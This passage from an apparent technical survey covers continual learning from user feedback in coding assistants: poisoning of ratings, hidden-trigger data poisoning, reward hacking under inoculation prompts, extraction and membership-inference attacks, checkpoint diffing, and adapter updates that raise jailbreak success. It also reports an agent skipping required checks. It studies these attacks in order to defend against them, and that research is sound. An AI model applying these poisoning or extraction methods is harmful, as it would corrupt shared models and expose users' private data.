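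Gmail's spam filter learned from users' labels, which spammers tried to manipulate. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), by a Google researcher, describes advanced groups of spammers who reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". They hoped to shift the filter's boundary between spam and legitimate email so that more of their emails would get through. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but Bursztein gives no figures for any damage.

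The spammers could write both the emails and the labels, so they had more control than a chatbot user who can only rate the model's answers. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker with this kind of control over 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, another spam filter, useless.

### Limits on each account

Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving each additional report less weight. The benefit of a limit depends on the price of another account. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a formula for this, developed for Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes. In simulations, roughly a thousand dishonest votes could change the rankings. Leaving out a one-off cost specific to leaderboards, an attack costs

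⌈*N*/*m*⌉ × *a* + *N* × *b*.

Here *N* is the number of ratings the attacker needs, *m* is the limit per account, *a* is the price of an account and *b* is the cost of each rating. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the text-message verification that a fake account needs cost an average of $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan in the year to July 2025. The table applies these prices to an attacker who needs 200 ratings, the number in the main LLM Hypnosis experiments, and assumes that the ratings themselves are free.

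| Limit per account | Accounts needed | Cost at the US price | Cost at the Japanese price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $0.26 | $4.93 |
| 50 ratings | 4 | $1.04 | $19.72 |
| 10 ratings | 20 | $5.20 | $98.60 |
| 1 rating | 200 | $52.00 | $986.00 |

Even the strictest limit adds little cost at the US price. The limit may help more by forcing the attacker to run 200 accounts that all favour the same unusual answer, a pattern the developer can look for. The attacker's cost would rise sharply if the developer trained only on paying customers. At a hypothetical $20 a month, 20 accounts would cost $400, but the developer would learn nothing from students and other free users.

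The period the limit covers is just as important. If the model is updated every five hours and an account may contribute ten ratings to each update, one account can supply 200 ratings in just over four days. A limit of ten per quarter would prevent this but also discard most of what regular users contribute.

Limits on ratings per customer most affect small groups of honest experts. Suppose only three customers use the assistant for COBOL, an old language that banks still rely on, and each gives 300 ratings a quarter. With a limit of ten per customer, the developer keeps 30 of their 900 ratings. Popular languages lose a much smaller share, because thousands of people contribute a few ratings each. The developer could allow more ratings per customer in rare languages, but an attacker would also have the most influence there, because there are few honest ratings to outweigh false ones.

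Requiring a login raises the price of an account, and it is little trouble for most honest users because they already have an email address or phone number. But some people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. Bursztein also warns that rate limits across the industry have helped create a busy market in fake and stolen accounts.

### Agreement among users

A developer can also require several independent users to support a change before the model learns it. This would stop an attacker with one account, but if the rule only counts accounts, an attacker can buy five for $1.30 at the US price. The developer therefore needs evidence that the accounts belong to different people, such as separate payment details, separate networks and long histories of ordinary use.

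Another option is to look for users whose ratings don't resemble anyone else's. The *Voting-Based Leaderboards* paper tests this by calculating how likely a user's sequence of votes would be if the user were honest. It flags the user if fewer than 1% of simulated honest users have votes at least as unusual. This caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target model was absent, but attackers who copied the public rankings in those votes easily escaped detection.

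Adding slight noise to the published rankings made attackers who copied them detectable again, but more noise also made the rankings less accurate for everyone. A coding assistant has no public ranking to copy, which may make it harder to imitate ordinary users, although an attacker can still guess that most programmers prefer working code.

At a 1% threshold, the test would wrongly flag about 10,000 of a million honest users even if they all shared the same preferences. Because real users' preferences differ, the errors would fall mostly on people with unusual needs, such as blind programmers who use screen readers and want differently formatted code. Similarly, if a rule requires five users to agree and only three customers use a particular library, the assistant can never learn from their corrections, even if all three agree.

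### Clipping one user's influence

Counting ratings ignores the fact that some change the model far more than others. Clipping limits the change instead. If *g* is the total gradient from one user's examples, the developer replaces it with

*g* × min(1, *C*/‖*g*‖),

where ‖*g*‖ is the length of the gradient and *C* is the longest one allowed. If an attacker controls *k* of *n* contributing accounts, those accounts can then shift the average gradient by at most *kC*/*n*.

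Clipping slows poisoning by coordinated accounts but doesn't stop it. With 20 accounts out of 100,000, the shift is at most 0.0002*C* per update, but the attacker's accounts all push in the same direction. Over 1,752 updates in a year, the shifts could add up to 0.35*C* if nothing opposed them. Hillel and colleagues suspect that most honest feedback pushes in unrelated directions and so does little to cancel the poison.

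In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) tested a related defence that limits the influence of individual comparisons rather than users. The attacker swaps the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs. In the simple models they study, a swap changes that pair's gradient by a fixed amount, which is larger when the two answers differ more. The developer can calculate this amount before training without knowing which labels are false, then remove or down-weight the pairs that could do the most damage.

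They tested this on 160,000 comparisons after flipping 30% of the labels, and measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped the most influential pairs, removing those pairs cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018, and reducing their weight cut it to 0.064. The benefit was much smaller when the attacker chose pairs to steer the model towards a specific target. With a penalty that kept both models near their starting point, the distance fell only from 0.130 to 0.118.

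These are good results against a severe attack, but the models used fixed text features and were much simpler than a full language model. The defence also removed 48,000 comparisons, including any honest ones with a high potential impact, so like Bach and colleagues' selection by gradient, it may discard some of the most useful feedback. For smaller attacks, Yang and colleagues found that the lost data and the penalty could do more harm than the attack.

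### Delay and quarantine

A waiting period gives the developer time to discover that 20 accounts belong to one person, or that a package many users "liked" is malicious. None of these studies measured how much a delay helps, which depends on what the developer learns in the meantime. The developer could keep most of the data on-policy by quarantining only ratings from new accounts or sudden bursts of similar ones. But honest newcomers would then have less influence than experienced users, and the model would be slowest to improve on beginners' problems.

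Training a copy of the model on only the quarantined data and looking for bad behaviour can give false reassurance. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers, with the name "Michael" in each request. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. A copy trained on these lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones from requests without the name answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

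According to Clarke and colleagues, the German habit in the poisoned lists alone could belong to either the task or the name. The clean lists involve the same task without the habit, so training links the habit to the name. Production logs are full of clean examples that resemble an attacker's, so the effect could plausibly occur there too, although Clarke and colleagues didn't study user ratings. A more reliable test would be to train one copy of the model on normal data and another on the same data plus the suspicious batch, but this would require two extra training runs.

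The same effect weakens inoculation prompting, the method from the previous section that presents a hack as acceptable during training. Clarke and colleagues used such a prompt while training a model on examples of reward hacking. When they mixed in clean examples, the model gave misaligned answers under that prompt 15.7% of the time, up from 6.7%, while its behaviour under a normal prompt stayed about the same.

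### Trusted data and independent checks

Bursztein also recommends a "golden dataset" of carefully chosen examples that every new version must handle correctly before release. Outsiders can't add to this dataset, so an attacker who corrupts the training data can't also change the test. This works well for a spam filter, where known attacks and normal emails cover much of what matters, but less well for an assistant that people can ask about anything. If an attack affects one request in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 random requests has about a 10% chance of including any affected request.

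A trusted dataset also reflects the people who made it. If a company's own engineers write all the examples and none of them uses COBOL, the tests can't show that feedback from COBOL programmers has improved the model. The tests may even block the update if it slightly lowers the score on more common languages.

Bursztein's advice to combine feedback with other signals before acting on it may be more useful for code. A security scanner can detect the disabled server check from LLM Hypnosis regardless of how many people upvoted it, and the pipeline can then exclude that code from rewards. This would also discard some feedback from honest programmers, who sometimes disable the check on purpose when they test software on their own machines. The scanner also can't catch flaws it wasn't designed or trained to recognise.

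A pipeline could also ignore ratings for answers that mostly repeat text from the user's prompt, since an attacker may have to supply a false claim before the model will produce it. This might work for a chatbot that answers factual questions, but in a coding assistant it would discard much honest feedback, because programmers often paste in code and ask for a small change.

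## Private data leaking through updated models

A model that learns from its users can repeat what they typed. Suppose the bank programmer's password gets past the filter for personal information and becomes part of a training example. If the assistant later writes it into another customer's configuration file, the bank has a security breach, and deleting the original chat won't undo it.

### How researchers measure memorisation

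A model has memorised an example if it can reproduce the example because it trained on it. A correct completion alone doesn't show memorisation, since any decent coding model can close a bracket correctly without having seen the file. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) compare two models, one trained with the example and one without. They give both models the first part of the example and count it as memorised only if the model trained on it produces a near-copy of the rest and the other doesn't.

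This is an extraction test, because it tries to make the model output the training text. Membership inference only tries to find out whether a particular text was in the training data. Even that can be harmful, for example if it confirms that someone consulted a medical chatbot. Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, the chance that the attack gives a random training example a higher score than a random example from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

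In 2021, Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2 could repeat passages from its pre-training text word for word. Membership inference has worked less well on pre-training data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) tested one of the strongest attacks on models with up to a billion parameters, and its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

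Production data usually enters later, during fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that fine-tuned models are much more vulnerable, because developers use far smaller datasets and often train on them several times.

### What fine-tuned models give away

In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) added invented personal details to medical and legal conversations and fine-tuned models on them. Their attacker knew only a person's name but could see the probability the model gave to each possible next token. The table shows how often the attacker's 50 best guesses included the correct detail for Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on the medical data.

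| Detail | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| City | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Date of birth | 0% | 0.2% |

The attacker could guess some email addresses and cities even before fine-tuning, because people often build email addresses from their names and many live in the same few cities. These leaks are modest, since the attacker still has 50 candidates to choose from, but they may be worse in larger models. When the attacker also had a summary of the person's symptoms, fine-tuning raised the share of email addresses that appeared in the attacker's top five guesses by 13.8 percentage points for a 14-billion-parameter model, 4.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, and not at all for a 3-billion-parameter model.

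Masking personal details before training led the model to leave placeholders in 36% of the medical replies that needed those details, such as emails to the user's doctor.

Counting only exact copies can miss much of the leaked data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave the open model OLMo 2 only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. It often wrote near-copies of its fine-tuning examples, with small changes such as different numbers in a multiple-choice question. Comparing strings of characters would have missed at least nine-tenths of them. However, the attacker must control how the software formats the model's input, which users of closed products normally can't do.

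An attacker can also use poisoning to increase leakage. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026), the attacker contributes training examples in which someone asks for a question on a topic, such as matrices, and the model supplies one. This teaches the model to recite questions. After release, the attacker requests questions on hundreds of topics and collects questions that other users had asked.

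In a 14-billion-parameter model, 50 such examples among about 5,000 honest ones let the attacker recover 8.8% of other users' questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%. An attacker who could contribute only through ordinary chats, where the model writes the replies, recovered 3.5% with 100 examples. The poisoned examples look like normal requests for practice questions, and the best of four filters detected them with an F1 score of only 0.38.

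### Why reinforcement learning leaks less

Fine-tuning raises the probability of a fixed text, whereas reinforcement learning changes the probability of text the model wrote, so a password in the user's message is never the training target. In Pappu and colleagues' experiments on code completion, the final model was unlikely to memorise examples used only to train the reward model. It could memorise prompts used in reinforcement learning, but the risk was low. Most of what the model had memorised in an earlier fine-tuning stage remained after reinforcement learning.

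This protection disappears if the private text is in the model's own output. If the assistant copies the bank's password into a configuration file and the programmer keeps the edit, the reward makes that exact output more likely. A developer should therefore filter the assistant's replies at least as carefully as users' messages.

Reinforcement learning also leaves traces of its training data that an attacker with enough access can detect. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each prompt from a model before and after training. They looked for changes in how often the answers were correct and in which answers the model tended to give. This method identified training prompts with an AUC of about 0.8, but it required the weights of both versions and worked poorly on prompts that the model could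 already solve. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) tested attacks on Qwen2-7B and found a far weaker trace after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning can expose private data that a model memorized earlier, even if the reinforcement learning data contain nothing private. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained models on 1,052 factual questions that contained no email addresses. They then asked the models for the addresses of 200 former Enron employees, excluding addresses that followed obvious patterns. The employees' emails are public and probably appeared in pre-training.

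For DeepSeek-V3.1, the share of addresses recovered rose from 15.5% to 37%. The model produced none of the 100 invented addresses used as a control, so it was recalling real ones rather than guessing. Its refusal rate didn't change, and its score on a short reasoning test held steady. The 37% comes from the checkpoint that leaked most, and the experiment covers only one kind of data. But if the effect is general, a harmless update in June could cause the model to reveal a password it memorised in January, and ordinary release tests would miss it.

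### Comparing two checkpoints

Repeated updates create a further leak, because an attacker can compare the model before and after each one. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, measured this with a differential score. For a phrase of *n* tokens, it is

Σ [*M*′(*tᵢ* | earlier tokens) − *M*(*tᵢ* | earlier tokens)],

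where *M* and *M*′ are the old and new models and the sum runs over the phrase's tokens. Each term is the rise in the probability of one token, so a five-token phrase can score at most 5. The attacker builds up phrases one token at a time and keeps those with the highest scores, without needing to know what the new data contain.

The researchers planted five-token phrases in several datasets and trained models with and without them. In a set of 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, a phrase of rare words scored about 3 after five insertions and nearly 4 after 50. They also trained a model on Reddit comments and retrained it with messages from a newsgroup on the Middle East. When they compared the two models to find likely continuations of the word "Turkey", "Turkey searched an American plane" ranked second. That sentence appeared six times in the new messages and never in the old data. It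 didn't rank in the top 10,000 when they searched using the new model alone.

In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) studied image classifiers, which output a probability for each possible label. Their attacker sent the same 100 images to a classifier before and after an update and recorded how the probabilities changed. The attacker also built a similar classifier, updated it 10,000 times with known images, and used the results to train another network to infer information about the images used in an update from the changes in probability.

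When the real update used a single image from a standard ten-label dataset, the attacker identified its label 96% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. With 100 new images, the attacker identified the most common label only 29% of the time. The effect of one example on a model is much easier to identify than the separate effects of many. The attack could also reconstruct rough versions of the images.

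Updating a coding assistant every five hours helps an attacker who compares versions of the model, because each update draws on fewer people than a quarterly one and any difference the attacker finds must come from a known five-hour period. But Cursor's updates use billions of tokens, which makes one person's data harder to find. The phrases in the Reddit experiment made up about one token in a million, which would be 1,000 tokens in an update of a billion. A password that appears once is perhaps a hundred times rarer, and reinforcement learning doesn't directly train the model to reproduce it.

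The most useful result for choosing a release schedule is that an extra stage of training before release reduced leakage. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained an existing model on new data that included a planted phrase, the phrase scored 3.27. When they then trained the model further on public data and gave the attacker only the final version, the score fell to 0.26. A developer who trains every five hours but releases once a week would similarly hide most intermediate checkpoints. But training would have to continue without users' reactions to each checkpoint, so this method doesn't suit a loop that needs on-policy data.

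Developers can also limit how much of a model's output users see. These attacks work best when the model returns its full list of probabilities, and returning only the few most likely tokens made the language-model attack less effective. A coding assistant that returns only text reveals even less, although an attacker could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times.

### Differential privacy

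Filters and restricted outputs reduce leaks without guaranteeing anything. Differential privacy offers a guarantee by adding randomness to training, so that the result would have been almost as likely without any one person's data. A training process *F* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's data, and any set *O* of possible results,

Pr[*F*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*F*(*D*′) ∈ *O*] + δ.

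With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, including someone's data can make any result at most about 1% more likely. With ε = 5, it can make a result up to about 148 times as likely. The term δ allows for rare failures and has to be tiny. A process that published each user's full history with a probability of one in a million would satisfy the definition of differential privacy with δ = 10⁻⁶. With a million users, it would expose one of them on average.

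The usual method changes one step of training. The developer first clips each contribution's gradient to a maximum length *C*, as in the defence against poisoning. The developer then adds random noise to the sum and divides by the number of contributions, *n*:

(1/*n*) × [Σ clipped *gᵢ* + noise].

The noise in each weight is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ*C*. One contribution can move the sum by at most *C*, so with a large enough σ, an observer can't tell whether it was included. The noise is also divided by *n*, so it distorts the result less when more people contribute. A five-hour update has perhaps 1/438 as many contributions as a quarterly one, so the same protection reduces its accuracy more.

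Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested differentially private training on a small dataset of about 900,000 tokens. Next-word accuracy fell from about 23% to 13.3% with ε = 111 and 11.9% with ε = 5. The attack no longer found the planted phrase, but the models mostly predicted very common words.

The strength of a privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Their guarantee covered single sequences of text, but a programmer may paste the same password into 50 conversations. A process that is ε-private for one record is only guaranteed to be 50ε-private for 50 records together. A product that learns from its users therefore needs to treat everything one person contributes as a single record.

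### How the cost grows with frequency

Each update reveals a little more about someone who contributes to all of them. In the simplest calculation, the values of ε add up. If every update has ε = 0.01, a person present in all 1,752 updates in a year has a total of

1,752 × 0.01 = 17.5.

That allows some results to become about 40 million times more likely, which is almost no guarantee at all. The advanced composition theorem gives a better limit for *k* updates:

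ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ′)) + *k*ε(e^ε − 1).

Here δ′ is an extra chance of failure that the developer accepts. With δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is 2.20 and the second is 0.18, for a total of about 2.4. The total is lower because random noise makes the person's participation look more likely in some updates and less likely in others, so the evidence partly cancels out. The failure probabilities still add, giving a total of *k*δ + δ′.

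A developer can lower the total by updating less often or by using each person's data in fewer updates.

| How often one person's data is used | Updates a year | Simple addition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every five hours | 1,752 | 17.5 | 2.4 |
| Once a day | 365 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Once a week | 52 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Once a quarter | 4 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Both limits are valid, so the developer can use the lower one, which for a few updates is the one calculated by simple addition. In all four rows, the model can still change every five hours, as long as different people contribute each time. But in the weekly row, the developer would discard most of what a daily user could teach the assistant.

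The larger difficulty is that reaching ε = 0.01 in a single update takes far more noise than developers have been willing to add.

### Differential privacy on phone keyboards

Google has used differential privacy in Gboard, its phone keyboard, which learns from what people type. Gboard suggests the next word using models trained by federated learning. Each phone downloads the current model, computes a change to it from the text on the phone, and sends only that change to a server, which combines it with changes from other phones.

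Federated learning keeps the text itself off Google's servers, but the combined model can still memorise it. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025) describes an attack by one participant on another. The attacker collects phrases that precede personal details in its own documents, prompts the shared model with them, and checks whether the model completes them with someone else's details.

In 2022, Google announced a Spanish-language Gboard model with a formal privacy guarantee for each device. About 6,500 phones took part in each of 2,000 training rounds, and each phone could contribute at most once every 24 hours. Google stated the guarantee as ρ = 0.81, a related measure that corresponds to an ε of about 9 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. This is a weak theoretical limit, since e⁹ is about 8,000, although the real leakage may be far lower.

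Google said the model was better than its predecessor, but the predecessor had also been trained with noise, though without a meaningful privacy guarantee, so the comparison doesn't show how much the noise reduced accuracy. VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that Google trained in 2025, gives a clearer idea. It was trained with ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and Google judged it comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

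Differential privacy suits a keyboard model, which is small and has millions of users typing similar sentences. It suits a coding assistant less well, because the model is much larger and much of its value lies in rare knowledge, such as how to use an obscure library. The noise it adds in training hides anything that only a few people contribute, whether a password or a useful correction.

### Deleting what a model has learned

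If a programmer deletes a chat containing a password, the model's developer can remove the chat from the log, but this doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it. The weights hold the combined effect of all the training data, so they contain no separate entry for that chat that the developer could delete.

The reliable remedy is to retrain without the deleted data, which researchers call exact unlearning. Sharded retraining reduces the computation this takes. The developer splits the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. To delete one record, the developer retrains only the model that used it. This saving disappears when many deletion requests arrive at once, because 100 requests spread at random will affect 99.4% of the parts on average (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

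Continuous updating makes exact unlearning even harder. If the programmer asks for deletion five days after the chat, the developer will have built 24 more checkpoints on top of the one trained on it. The developer would have to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the later updates. But those updates used on-policy data from models already trained on the deleted chat, so the replies and users' reactions to them might have been different without the chat.

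Even perfect deletion can expose the data to someone who kept the old model. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, combined the predictions of the old and new models as follows:

log *q* = log *p*(new) + *w* × [log *p*(old) − log *p*(new)].

When *w* is above 1, the formula exaggerates whatever the deletion removed. Suppose *w* = 2, and the old model gives one word a probability of 10% and another 20%. After deletion, the first falls to 1% and the second stays at 20%. The formula then gives the first word five times the weight of the second, although the second was twice as likely under the old model.

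The researchers gave the attacker the first half of each deleted passage. The table shows how often the attacker recovered the rest exactly in one of their tests.

| Models the attacker can use | Phi-1.5 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| New model only | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Old model only | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Both | 22.4% | 43.8% |

Deletion therefore protected the passages well from anyone who could use only the new model. The attack that uses both the old and new models needs their token probabilities, so it is mainly a risk when people can download the models or when an attacker saved detailed outputs before the deletion.

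Approximate unlearning avoids full retraining by adjusting the existing weights, for instance by training the model to refuse questions about the deleted material. This takes much less computation but doesn't guarantee that the material is gone, and the refusals can reveal what the developer removed. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, asked such models systematically chosen questions about possible subjects. They identified every subject the models had been trained to forget and reconstructed up to 95% of the deleted prompts.

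### When regulators order deletion

Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition and kept photos from deactivated accounts. The company had to delete the photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with them. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar requirement in a 2022 settlement over data its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent. In December 2024, the EU's board of national data protection authorities said that regulators could order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model if this was proportionate.

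Such an order could be very costly for a continuously updated product. If unlawful data entered training 60 days earlier, 288 later checkpoints might derive from it, including the one in use. The developer would need an older checkpoint unaffected by that data and a record of which data each update used.

The start-up Scatter Lab trained the South Korean chatbot Iruda on private messages and released it in December 2020 with the personality of a 20-year-old student. Iruda attracted hundreds of thousands of users, but Scatter Lab withdrew it within about three weeks, after it made hateful remarks about minorities and users reported real names and addresses in its replies.

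Scatter Lab had taken the training data from its apps, which analysed users' KakaoTalk messages to give relationship advice. In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that the company had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. The apps' privacy policies mentioned "developing new services", but the commission decided that users could not have expected this to include a chatbot. Scatter Lab had also collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent, and had posted some messages on GitHub. The commission fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $93,000.

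Iruda could leak private messages without memorising them. According to the commission, it chose its replies from a database of about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written in KakaoTalk conversations. Differential privacy in training would not have stopped it from sending one of those sentences to a stranger. The database was easy to delete, though, and Scatter Lab had promised in January to destroy both it and the conversation model.

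## Storing what is learned in weights, adapters or memory

Private data and poisoned feedback can spread from one customer to another because everyone uses the same weights. The developer could instead store what the coding assistant learns from each customer separately and use it only for that customer. A student then could not receive the bank's password, and an attacker with a free account could not change the code that the bank receives. The developer could store these lessons in a separate adapter for each customer, or as text to add to the model's input.

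### Three levels of continual learning

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels of continual learning by where a system keeps what it learns.

1. In-context learning keeps information in the conversation. If a programmer asks the assistant to indent with tabs, it does so until the session ends.
2. Storage-based learning writes information to an external store, which the system can read in later sessions. The store might hold facts about a project, or written skills like those in the OpenClaw experiments.
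3. Parameter-based learning changes the model's weights, so the effect lasts without anything being added to the input.

A product can combine all three. Adapters belong to the third level because they consist of weights. The most common kind, LoRA, changes the output of a block of weights *W* from *Wx* to

(*W* + *BA*)*x*,

where *x* is the block's input and *B* and *A* are two much narrower blocks. Training changes only *B* and *A*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of width 16 adds 131,072, or less than 1%. A company can therefore afford to store many adapters, and removing one leaves the shared model as it was.

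These levels don't determine reach, the set of users and sessions that a learned change affects. An adapter can last for only one conversation, while a text memory can serve a whole company. GitHub Copilot, for example, shares stored facts about a repository with everyone who uses its memory feature there, but only for work on that repository.

| | Conversation | Stored text | Adapter | Shared weights |
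|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One session | Usually one user, project or company | One session, customer or group | Every user |
| Inspection | People can read it | People can read it, if they have time | Mostly by testing behaviour | Mostly by testing behaviour |
| Deletion | Disappears with the session | Single entries are easy to delete, but not everything derived from them | Easy to delete whole, hard to delete in part | Requires retraining or an older checkpoint |
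| What it can learn | Whatever fits in the input | Facts, conventions and procedures | Facts and habits, from limited data | Facts and habits, from everyone's data |

Stored text is easy to write and interpret, as *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) notes, but it helps only if the system retrieves the right entry at the right time. Weights don't need retrieval, but *Panini* (2026) points out that they offer no built-in way to trace an item to its source or remove it. According to *Physical AI* (2026), separate modules such as adapters isolate changes, but the system must store them and choose between them. Shared weights let a lesson from one task help with others, but also allow the interference described in the section on drift.

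Even memories stored as text can be harder to delete than users expect. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, asking the agent to forget a memory stored online only downvotes it. To delete it permanently, the user has to open GitHub's settings. Deleting a fact about a repository removes it for everyone who works on that repository.

### Whether text or weights work better

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time*, compared learning in context, in weights and in both, using the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. They chose 109 tasks from four environments: a code repository with bugs to fix, a set of simulated apps, a simulated science laboratory, and a financial database with faulty queries. Tasks in the same environment had much in common, so an agent that learned the environment could work faster on later tasks.

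The agent learned in context by keeping records of its earlier attempts in its input, and in weights by training an adapter with reinforcement learning. The researchers scored its 16 attempts at each new task before it could learn from them, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. The table shows average success rates with the record-selection method that worked best overall.

| Environment | No learning | Weights only | Context only | Both |
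|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Simulated apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Science laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Context alone gave most of the benefit. Its average was 2.2 percentage points below the combined method's, and with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, that gap could be chance. But adding reinforcement learning raised the average under all four ways of selecting records that the researchers tried.

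Context also had a drawback that these averages don't show. With past attempts in its input, the agent spent less time looking up things it already knew, but it also skipped checks that each new task required. In the database environment, it increasingly submitted answers without running any queries, and it gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking. A coding assistant that remembers the bank's systems well might similarly become too confident about code that has since changed.

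Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *CLaaS*. CLaaS, short for "continual learning as a service", puts the training loop behind an ordinary chat interface, so a product can connect by changing one line of code. The system answers requests and stores each conversation with its reward, while a separate process trains an adapter on random samples of the stored conversations and loads each new version into the running server.

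A real user makes a request only once, so CLaaS uses the same conversation in several updates. This reuse leads to the problem of old data described earlier. With one training method, results improved as the system kept conversations for longer, up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50.

In the test, Qwen3-8B had to follow several complicated rules while another model tried to get it to break them, changing tactics as Qwen3-8B improved. After 100 such scenarios, Qwen3-8B followed the rules 75.2% of the time with the best method of updating weights, compared with 27.2% without learning and 24.1% with past examples in its context. The 75.2% includes scenarios the model had already trained on. On scenarios it had not yet trained on, the average was 61.2%, compared with 28.3% with past examples in context.

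The best method in CLaaS was self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees feedback and teaches the original to respond well without it. When Mirtaheri and colleagues tested self-distillation on their tasks, it did slightly worse than no learning (27.1%). So neither result supports the claim that one place to store learning is generally better.

A plausible explanation is that the tasks called for different kinds of learning. An agent in a code repository mostly needs facts, such as where a function is, and can use them as soon as they are in its input. A model under pressure to break a rule already has the rule in its input but needs a stronger habit of following it. Both studies also got feedback from automatic checkers, which are more reliable than users' reactions.

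The best evidence from a product is for memory stored as text. GitHub (2026) randomly gave some users of its coding agent a memory of facts about their repositories. Developers merged 90% of the changes the agent proposed with the memory and 83% without it. In code review, positive feedback on comments rose from 75% to 77%. Two months later, GitHub announced that the feature would be on by default for individual subscribers (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

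### Adapters that learn during a conversation

An adapter that lasts for one conversation can't affect anyone else, but the user chooses the text it learns from. In *Adaptation or Poisoning*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user could exploit this to make a model answer harmful requests.

In their system, each session starts with an adapter that has no effect. The model answers message *q*ₜ using the adapter φₜ₋₁, then takes one training step that makes the text of the message easier to predict:

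φₜ = *U*(φₜ₋₁, *q*ₜ).

The function *U* stands for that training step. The system doesn't train on the model's replies, and it discards the adapter when the session ends. Developers use this kind of learning to help a model adjust to unfamiliar subjects or styles.

Feng and colleagues prepared 100 sequences of 12 related requests, each ending in a harmful one. They ran every sequence twice on four open-weight models, once with the adapter updating after each of the first 11 messages and once with it frozen. A conversation can make a model less likely to refuse even without updates, and the frozen runs measure how much of the effect comes from this. The table shows how often the final request succeeded, with a single attempt and with the best of ten.

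| Model | One try, frozen → updating | Ten tries, frozen → updating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 72% | 67% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% → 63% | 69% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% → 31% | 20% → 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% → 23% | 19% → 43% |
| Average rise | 13.00 points | 22.25 points |

It may seem odd that learning to predict a question makes a model more willing to answer it. The approximation from the section on drift helps to explain this. If *g* is the gradient of the log-probability of a harmful answer, then 11 updates change that log-probability by about

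*g* · Δφ₁ + *g* · Δφ₂ + … + *g* · Δφ₁₁.

Updating the model on a question also tends to make a matching answer more likely, so when the messages are closely related to the final request, most of these terms should be positive and add up.

A control experiment supports this account. The model answered the same requests, but the adapter learned from other text: harmless questions on the same subject, harmful questions on a different subject, or unrelated instructions. Success rates stayed within 8 points of the frozen sessions with one try and within 11 points with ten tries. Most of the rise disappeared, so updating was dangerous mainly because the attacker chose what the model learned.

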